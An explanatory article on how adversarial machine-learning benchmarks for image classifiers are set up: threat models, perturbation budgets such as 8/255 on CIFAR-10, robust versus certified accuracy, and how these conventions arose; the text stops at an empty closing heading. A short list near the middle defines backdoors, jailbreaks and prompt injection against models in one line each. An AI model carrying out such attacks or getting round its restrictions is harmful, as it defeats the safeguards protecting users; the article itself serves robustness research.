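# Standard scenarios in adversarial machine learning benchmarks and how they are chosen

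## What a standard scenario fixes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Much of it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A small, deliberate change to the picture can often make such a program return the wrong label while a person sees no difference. Most researchers who propose an attack or a defence show how well it works in one of a few conventional settings. The best known uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker alter each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. A standard scenario is a setting of this kind that many papers reuse so that readers can compare their results.

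Standard scenarios let researchers compare defences across a large body of work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. If each paper chose its own images, limits on the attacker and scoring method, nobody could say which defence was better.

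### The attacker and the permitted change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Whether an input counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, which a threat model specifies. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, so no defence would be robust against them.

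The attacker's goal can be untargeted or targeted. Let C(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x, and let y be the true label. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds when the adversarial image x_adv gets any wrong label (C(x_adv) ≠ y). A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is a label the attacker chose beforehand. In some applications, only one kind of mistake is useful to the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to classify malware as harmless and has no use for the opposite error.

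An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the defence and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. Robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not vice versa.

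Capability, for images, usually means a limit on how far the altered picture may lie from the original. The set of allowed changes is the perturbation set, Δ, and the number that limits their size is the perturbation budget, ε. Size needs a yardstick, and two are in common use. For a change δ that adds δ₁ to the first pixel value, δ₂ to the second and so on:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

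The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every value by that amount, which gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which rules out that change but lets the attacker shift one value by half its range if the others stay fixed, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

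### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. For n test images x₁ … xₙ with true labels y₁ … yₙ:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\,\big]$$

The bracket is worth 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image adds to the total only if no change δ in Δ produces a wrong label. Random testing is a poor way to find such a change. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

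Testing every allowed version of an image is also infeasible. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings per value. A photograph with 3,072 values therefore has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions.

A cleverer method would have to exploit the structure of the network, but the activation functions make this difficult. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative within Δ splits the problem into two cases, so the number of cases can double with each one. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification algorithm of that name, proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. For every known algorithm for NP-complete problems, the worst-case running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size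 of the problem.

Exact verification is more feasible in practice than the theory might suggest, at least for small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network tested at the 8/255 budget. The winning program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. It certified 35.49% of them and left 134 undecided, so the exact robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. But the network had been trained to be easy to verify, and it labels only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. Verification also quickly gets harder as networks grow. At a budget of 2/255, a wider version of the same design left 1,433 images undecided, compared with 658 for the narrower one.

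For most networks, then, researchers find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. An attack searches part of Δ for a change δ that produces a wrong label. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but the attack can miss such a δ if it lies outside the part searched. The share of images still classified correctly after the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A certificate gives the lower bound. One simple method, interval bound propagation, takes the lowest and highest value each pixel can have and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network could produce. If the true label has the highest score even in the worst case within that range, the image is robust. If not, the image may still be robust, because the range can include outputs the network would never produce for these pixel values.

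The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at 8/255. The network they trained with certification in mind has 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified accuracy, a gap of less than one percentage point. The network they trained only to resist attacks has 41.99% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, so they list its certified accuracy as roughly zero. The second network may well be more robust, but the verifier could not show this.

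Both kinds of bound can mislead. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. A stronger standard attack lowered this to 18.5%, and a simple attack adapted to the model lowered it to 7.4%. All three numbers are valid upper bounds, but the first was nearly useless. Certificates depend on correct software, and in the 2026 competition eight of thirteen verification tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

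Whether an attack gives an upper or a lower bound depends on what a paper measures. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage an attacker can do instead of the accuracy that remains, so the attack gives the lower bound and the certificate gives the upper bound.

### The fields of a scenario

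A standard scenario fixes six settings. The middle column below lists them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, following the rules of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain. The model-type entry mentions gradients, the slopes an attacker can use to work out which way to change each pixel.

| Field | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Entries in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 test set: 10,000 photographs, ten classes | CIFAR-100, ImageNet |
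| Model type | Classifier with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time | Randomised classifiers |
| Perturbation set and budget | ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2 norm, ε = 0.5; for ImageNet, ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255 |
| Attacker knowledge | White-box | Black-box |
| Attack procedure | AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks | A single attack with a set number of steps |
| Metric | Robust accuracy, alongside ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy; attack success rate; average size of the smallest successful change |

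The attacker's goal has no row because the metric determines it. Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as an error, so the attack is untargeted. The budget comes from earlier papers, where it was meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. Real attackers may not respect any such limit, and Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this type "highly limited".

A threat model specifies only part of a standard scenario. It covers the permitted changes and the attacker's knowledge and goal, but not the images, networks, search procedure or score. An attack is a search procedure, which is only one component of a scenario, and the same attack can be used in many scenarios. "Benchmark" is a looser term. Ladner and colleagues use it for a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. RobustBench is a benchmark in a broader sense.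 It has separate leaderboards for different datasets and perturbation sets, so it contains several standard scenarios.

To see how the score is calculated, suppose a model correctly labels nine out of ten test images without an attack. Two attacks and a verifier are then each run on all ten images.

| Images | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | right | proof of robustness |
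| 4, 5 | right | right | right | out of time |
| 6, 7 | right | wrong | right | no proof |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | no proof |
| 9 | right | right | wrong | no proof |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no proof |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%. Accuracy is 60% under attack A alone and 70% under attack B alone. Under the formula, an image counts as robust only if the model labels it correctly under every permitted change. An image that either attack changes to a wrong label therefore does not count, and the two attacks together give 50%, the figure that a paper using only the attacks would report. Averaging the two results to 65% would be a mistake, which Croce and colleagues list among the flaws of an earlier benchmark. Image 10 is excluded even without an attack, because the model mislabels the original and leaving an image unchanged is also permitted. The verifier has proved three images robust,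 so the true robust accuracy is 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on images 4 and 5.

### What happens when one field changes

The same table can also be used to calculate an attack success rate. The two attacks made the model mislabel four of the nine images it had labelled correctly, a rate of 44%. If the image it had already mislabelled also counts as a success, the rate is five out of ten, or 50%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must have been labelled correctly.

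Real networks show larger differences in accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network against different attacks, keeping the weights and the 8/255 budget the same. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under a white-box attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Under projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the permitted set after each, accuracy was 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

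They also kept the seven-step attack and varied the attacker's knowledge. An attacker without access to the network can compute adversarial examples on a substitute and hope they also fool the network. With an independently trained copy as the substitute, the network's accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the attacker had access to the network. With a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% the network reaches without an attack.

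Suppose a second team publishes a defence with 50% robust accuracy under the twenty-step white-box attack. This is better than the first defence's 45.8% under the same attack, but it looks worse when compared with the first defence's 56.1% from the single-step test.

Results measured at different budgets are also hard to compare. Every change that fits within 2/255 also fits within 8/255, so a larger budget cannot raise a given model's robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues certify 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at the smaller budget and 35.84% at the larger, using networks of the same design trained separately for each budget. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the first came from a far better method. Results measured under different norms are not comparable at all. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that stays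 within some ℓ∞ limit but exceeds that ℓ2 length may be useful research but does not refute the claim.

### Other families of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model mislabels it. Researchers have also built scenarios for several other families of attack. The definitions here follow Vassilev and colleagues and, for model stealing, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023).

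- Data poisoning: the attacker controls part of the data from which the model learns.
- Backdoors: the attacker plants a hidden pattern during training, and the model misbehaves in a chosen way whenever an input contains it.
- Model stealing: the attacker copies a model's functionality without the owner's consent, usually by querying it.
- Membership inference: the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.
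- Jailbreaks: the user of a generative model gets around the restrictions on what it may output.
- Prompt injection: the attacker exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to its own trusted instructions.

Success rates are not comparable across attack families. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a backdoor that triggers a chosen behaviour and a printed patch that makes a system fail at its task, whose success rates measure different risks. The meaning of the attacker's budget also varies. In poisoning, it is the fraction of the training data that the attacker may alter, and in model stealing, it is the number of queries. For attacks on language models, Schwinn and colleagues list the budget as "no constraints".

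## How datasets and perturbation budgets came to be paired

Researchers usually test attacks on image classifiers with one of three datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in a thousand classes. Their creators wanted to measure ordinary recognition, so they set no limit on what an attacker may change. Later papers on adversarial examples added these limits, called perturbation budgets. By about 2020 the conventional ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the conventional ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5. Some early papers gave reasons for their budgets, but mostly different budgets became standard.

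### The first budgets

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the ℓ∞ norm to the field with an argument about how images are stored. Image files often keep only 8 bits per value, so they discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier therefore has no good reason to respond to a perturbation that changes each value by less than that. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm is the natural way to express this condition.

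Classifiers respond to small perturbations because many small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker can raise the output by εmn by shifting every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifts of only 1/255 raise the output by about twelve times the average weight magnitude.

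Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.007, which they chose to match the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. For MNIST they used 0.25, reasoning that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should cope with changes of up to 0.25 in either direction, and that people can still read the altered digits. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 and gave no reason. This 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range, because they had preprocessed the images, which left a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

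*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) traces the use of the ℓ∞ norm back to the storage argument. That argument does not cover the budgets in use today, because a change of 8/255 is eight storage steps and a change of 0.3 is about 76.

Researchers tried many budgets on ImageNet. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites tests by Kurakin and colleagues, who used a single-step attack with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The error rate stayed at around 63–69% across this range, and such results gave researchers little reason to prefer one budget to another.

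### The budgets that caught on

The 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues made the perturbation limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 conventional. They chose the ℓ∞ norm because the permitted changes should keep an image looking similar, and earlier work had treated an ℓ∞ limit as a natural way to express this. They give no reason for either number.

Mądry and colleagues argue for an upper limit on the budget. In response to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, they object that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. This argument rules out 0.7 but gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.25.

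Mądry and colleagues may have chosen 0.3 because it was the largest budget at which their training method worked, though they do not say so. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain their MNIST network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed at every budget above 0.3.

A budget of 0.3 is also easier to withstand on MNIST than it sounds, because a network can undo most of the attack by rounding each pixel. A blank pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 still rounds to 0, and an ink pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 still rounds to 1. Mądry and colleagues inspected their network and found that it did something close to this. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each ignored pixel values below a threshold. Rounding does not help much on CIFAR-10, because photographs have pixel values throughout the range.

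In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied detectors, programs meant to flag adversarial images, and warned against testing on MNIST alone. Two similar detectors caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker did not know about them. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with false alarms on 40% of ordinary images. RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, but not for MNIST.

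The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was in use before RobustBench adopted it. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) compares two CIFAR-10 networks, trained with the same method but different settings, at ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0. Which network ranks higher depends on the budget. The second has higher robust accuracy at 0.5 (71.02% against 68.81%), while the first does better at 1.0 (43.80% against 39.53%).

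Perturbation budgets for ImageNet have become smaller. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, lists the budgets for which earlier teams had built or tested their defences. Three ImageNet defences in the list have a budget of 16/255, while RobustBench uses 4/255.

Researchers often evaluate certified defences at smaller budgets. Dong and colleagues list one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and Ladner and colleagues and Melis and colleagues both report results at 2/255 and 8/255. The smaller budget is easier to certify because fewer units in the network can switch between active and inactive, which is probably why researchers keep using it.

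Croce and colleagues set their budgets using thresholds "established in the literature", which are meant to leave true labels unchanged. They do not name a particular paper as the source.

| Dataset and norm | Budget | Where it appears | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.25 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Pixels are nearly binary, and people can still read the digits |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | None given |
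| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.1, after preprocessing | Goodfellow and colleagues | None given |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | None given |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, certified | 2/255 | A defence listed by Dong and colleagues | Probably ease of certification |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues | Earlier practice; true labels should not change |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.007 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Smallest bit of an 8-bit image |
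| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 16/255 | Three defences listed by Dong and colleagues | Each defence's own setting |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | Croce and colleagues | Earlier practice; true labels should not change |

### How a choice becomes a convention

A budget with no stated reason can still become standard if each new paper gains something by reusing it, as happened with 8/255.

The pairing of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 started with Mądry and colleagues, who reported 45.8% accuracy under their twenty-step attack. That result held up when those of other defences did not. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven seemed strong only because they left attackers without useful gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Four of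 the seven were CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 0.031, a rounded form of 8/255, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, which made it the obvious one for new defences to beat.

Mądry and colleagues also released their code and invited others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in public challenges. Because they had trained these networks for particular budgets, people who tested against them tended to adopt the same budgets. *ReabsNet* (2017), which proposes a different defence for MNIST, takes the limit of 0.3 from the challenge "in consideration of fairness" and counts any attack that needs a larger change as a failure. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) gives the availability of pretrained networks as its reason for using MNIST and CIFAR-10 in its comparison with the method of Mądry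 and colleagues. Dong and colleagues likewise chose defences whose code and trained weights were public.

Comparison tables made the budget harder to change. A researcher who tests a new defence at 8/255 can copy earlier results into the table, but one who prefers 6/255 has to obtain every earlier defence and attack it again. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced a training method called TRADES, shows this effect. It uses an MNIST budget of 0.1 in an experiment on the method's own settings, but 0.3 in the table that compares TRADES with earlier defences, the same as in the row for Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 part of the table repeats five results from Athalye and colleagues, four of them at 0.031.

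TRADES in turn became a baseline with its own settings. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) uses the TRADES test budget and step size "for fair comparison". It also notes that the TRADES researchers started their test attack from a random point, which did not match the description in their paper. It therefore retests the TRADES network with a random start, which was possible only because the weights had been released.

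The convention later grew to include training details. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that fair comparison requires the same implementation details as well as the same network design. Its default settings are a batch size of 128, an initial learning rate of 0.1, and a ten-step training attack with a step size of 2/255. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) lists the same values and calls them "common experimental settings".

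Reviewers probably add to the pressure, although the evidence is indirect. A reviewer can most easily judge whether a new defence beats TRADES from results at the TRADES budget. Phrases such as "for fair comparison" suggest that authors expect the question.

RobustBench then made this habit a rule. Its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard accepts results at 8/255, and Croce and colleagues plan to add other threat models once these "become widely accepted in the community". This is sensible, because a leaderboard with two entries allows little comparison. It also favours budgets that are already popular, since a new budget needs many results before it gets a leaderboard, and researchers have less reason to produce results for a budget without one. When Croce and colleagues counted their entries, CIFAR-10 had 63 under ℓ∞ and 18 under ℓ2, while ImageNet had six under ℓ∞.

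The same process affected attacks. Croce and colleagues note that researchers commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on just two public networks per dataset, one from Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. On the leaderboard for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best two attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. By then, some attacks may have fitted these networks too closely. Galloway and colleagues had warned in 2018 that scores at a single budget are convenient for researchers but reward overfitting to one threat model.

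### Why small images lasted

MNIST and CIFAR-10 also needed little computation. In adversarial training, the method behind both TRADES and the networks of Mądry and colleagues, each training step attacks the current network and then updates its weights using the altered images. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. This fits the TRADES paper's estimate that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

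Robust networks also need to be large. Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, which raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under a twenty-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%. Very small networks that they trained against a strong attack classified every image the same way.

Testing robustness takes far more computation on ImageNet. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) measured how long several benchmarks take to attack one ImageNet image on a common mid-sized network. RobustBench's procedure took 48 seconds on average, and another benchmark took 360. At 48 seconds each, 10,000 images would take more than five days. Maho and colleagues argue that such slowness had kept other benchmarks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

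Researchers who use ImageNet often test on a sample of its images. Athalye et al., Dong et al. and Maho et al. each used 1,000. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error from sampling is about three percentage points with 1,000 images and about one point with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Two defences that differ by a point or two are therefore hard to rank on an ImageNet sample of 1,000.

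### 0.031 and 8/255

Some papers give the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.031. Athalye and colleagues explain that this corresponds to 8/256 (0.03125). The usual 8/255 (0.03137) also rounds to 0.031. The rounding is harmless as shorthand in a table, but it changes the budget when someone enters 0.031 into the software as the actual limit, as the TRADES researchers did for both training and testing. The limit is then 7.905 instead of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 1.2% smaller.

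In a late-2020 version of the RobustBench leaderboard's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, six CIFAR-10 entries, including TRADES, carry a note that they use a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). They are marked because a smaller budget can raise a defence's score but cannot lower it.

The TRADES entry can be used to estimate the advantage. Its network labels 84.92% of unaltered images correctly and has 53.08% robust accuracy at 0.031, a loss of 31.84 points over 7.905 units of budget. If accuracy fell evenly, it would drop about 4.0 points per unit, and the missing 0.095 units would lower it by about another 0.4 points. The true figure depends on how steeply accuracy falls near the limit.

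Even a difference of 0.4 points can change the order of the list. The highest of the six marked entries had 53.57%, just ahead of two unmarked entries with 53.51% and 53.42%. By the same estimate, it would drop below both at the full 8/255. The difference hardly matters for other entries, such as the one of the six that had 18.50%, more than ten points below the entry above it.

The gap is larger if the attacker has to save the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file. Colour values in such a file are whole numbers, so a limit of 7.905 permits a change of at most 7, while a limit of 8/255 permits a change of 8. Most attacks produce values that such a file can't store, which Maho and colleagues consider a mistake.

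Most networks take input values from 0 to 1, but some take values from −1 to 1, where a change of 0.031 alters the picture only half as much. Writing the budget as a fraction of 255 makes the intended scale clearer. For the ℓ2 norm, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* uses 128/255, or about 0.502, where RobustBench uses 0.5.

### What would count as a reasoned choice

A perturbation budget is justified if it is based on something other than earlier results. That basis could be the precision of stored images, a test of which altered images people still label correctly, or, for a real application, what an attacker can physically do. By this standard, the budgets of 0.25 for MNIST and 0.007 for ImageNet were justified when Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them. No reason was given for the 0.3 that replaced 0.25 on MNIST or for the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10. Maho and colleagues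 say that most benchmarks use budgets that are "set arbitrarily".

In the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) writes that 8/255 became standard because larger changes could alter the label a person would give, citing a 2020 paper. If true, that is a reason to keep the budget, but it cannot explain why Mądry and colleagues chose it in 2017. Basart also calls limits of this kind "somewhat arbitrary".

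Requiring that perturbations preserve the true label only sets a maximum budget. If changes of up to 8/255 never alter a true label, then neither do changes of up to 6/255 or 4/255. Researchers could choose a single number by measuring the largest safe change for each dataset, but for CIFAR-10 they settled on 8/255 mainly because earlier papers had used it.

It is also possible to avoid choosing a budget. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the budget and compare whole curves. Maho and colleagues reduce the curve to one number. They found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the distortion D grows, where D is the root-mean-square change to the pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255:

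$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D} \qquad\qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here η(D) is the accuracy at distortion D, λ is the rate of decline, and D₁/₂ is the distortion that halves the original accuracy. Under white-box attack, D₁/₂ was 0.10 for an ordinary version of one ImageNet network and 2.56 for an adversarially trained version. Measuring D₁/₂ doesn't require choosing a budget, but it does require choosing a norm. Maho and colleagues chose one based on ℓ2, and the networks could rank differently under ℓ∞.

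## What a perturbation budget permits

Robust accuracy counts an error whenever a permitted change makes a classifier return a label other than the original. This is fair only if the original label still fits the altered image. If the budget lets an attacker turn a horse into something people would call a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is marked wrong even though people would give the same label. A budget should therefore be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label. The standard budget for MNIST is far too large to meet this requirement, and the one for CIFAR-10 is probably too large for several per cent of the images.

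### The label-preservation test

Let O(x) be the label people would give to image x. The test is whether

$$O(x+\delta) = O(x)\quad\text{for every test image } x \text{ and every } \delta\in\Delta$$

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest change to an image x that makes people see a different class. A budget is valid if it is below ε\*(x) for every image, so a single image with a small ε\*(x) can rule it out. A network is too sensitive if it changes its answer when people would not, and too invariant if it keeps its answer when people would change theirs. Robust accuracy penalises excess sensitivity but counts the answers that result from excess invariance as correct.

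Nobody can compute ε\*(x), because it depends on human judgement, but the distances between images in a dataset provide an indirect check. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image datasets, apart from a few noisy examples, the closest images from different classes are separated by three to seven times the usual ℓ∞ budget. A classifier could therefore label all of these images correctly under every permitted change. But a permitted change might still alter the label that people would give an image. The nearest dog in the dataset may be far from a given horse, while an image outside the dataset that people would call a dog is much closer. MNIST, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, consists of centred and straightened digits, so it may leave out such in-between shapes.

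Norms also measure similarity poorly. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19, although random noise of the same length is barely visible. A norm would match human judgement only if every image of the same class were closer to the original than every image of another class. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, since one could use it to label any new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. With an ordinary norm, a budget small enough to exclude changes that alter the label also excludes many harmless changes.

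*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm, from ℓ0 (the number of changed values) to ℓ∞, matched human perception. It also examines 27 highly cited papers that used such norms. About half used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

### Converting between norms and datasets

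If an attacker changes all n values of an image by ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. The table compares this length with the conventional ℓ2 budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.0 as the conventional budget for ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 length of a full ℓ∞ change | 1.74 | 6.09 |
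| ℓ2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Change per value if spread evenly over the ℓ2 budget | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |

The ImageNet ℓ∞ budget allows half as much change per value as the CIFAR-10 one. But an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so changing every value by the full budget produces a perturbation 3.5 times as long in ℓ2 norm. Doubling an image's width and height doubles the ℓ2 length of the same visible change. An ℓ2 budget therefore means little without the image size, and a defence that withstands an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet has not withstood six times as much change as one that withstands 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

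The ℓ2 budgets in the table are not necessarily easier to withstand than the ℓ∞ budgets, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change in fewer values. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 lets an attacker shift 900 values by a tenth of their range, or about 25/255, which is more than six times what the ℓ∞ budget allows for any value. Scionis and colleagues used the standard attack ensemble AutoAttack to test one ImageNet network that its developers had trained against ℓ∞ changes. The network kept 45.2% accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget and 6.5% at the ℓ2 budget.

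Even within one norm, the distance between classes does not determine how robust a network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares versions of MNIST whose classes are equally far apart. Networks were less robust on a smoothed version than on the original or on a version with only black and white pixels.

### MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether changes within a perturbation budget preserve the labels of MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar digit of another class, using small shifts and rotations to align them, and then altered the original within the budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty volunteers labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of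 them agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling does not explain these results. Each success proves that the digit can be altered within the budget so that its label changes, while a failure may only mean that nobody found such an alteration. At the standard budget of 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people could therefore score at most about 75–80%.

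Certificates don't help, because they also rely on the assumption that the original label stays right. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4 on their altered digits. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its output matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but for most of these images it guarantees a label that people would call wrong.

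This is probably partly because the rounding that helps networks withstand attacks on MNIST also erases faint grey strokes that turn one digit into another for a human reader. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues agreed with people on none of the program's successful alterations at 0.3, compared with 33% for an undefended network. That comparison used only about 20 images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on label-changing images. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack reduced the problem, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

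### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

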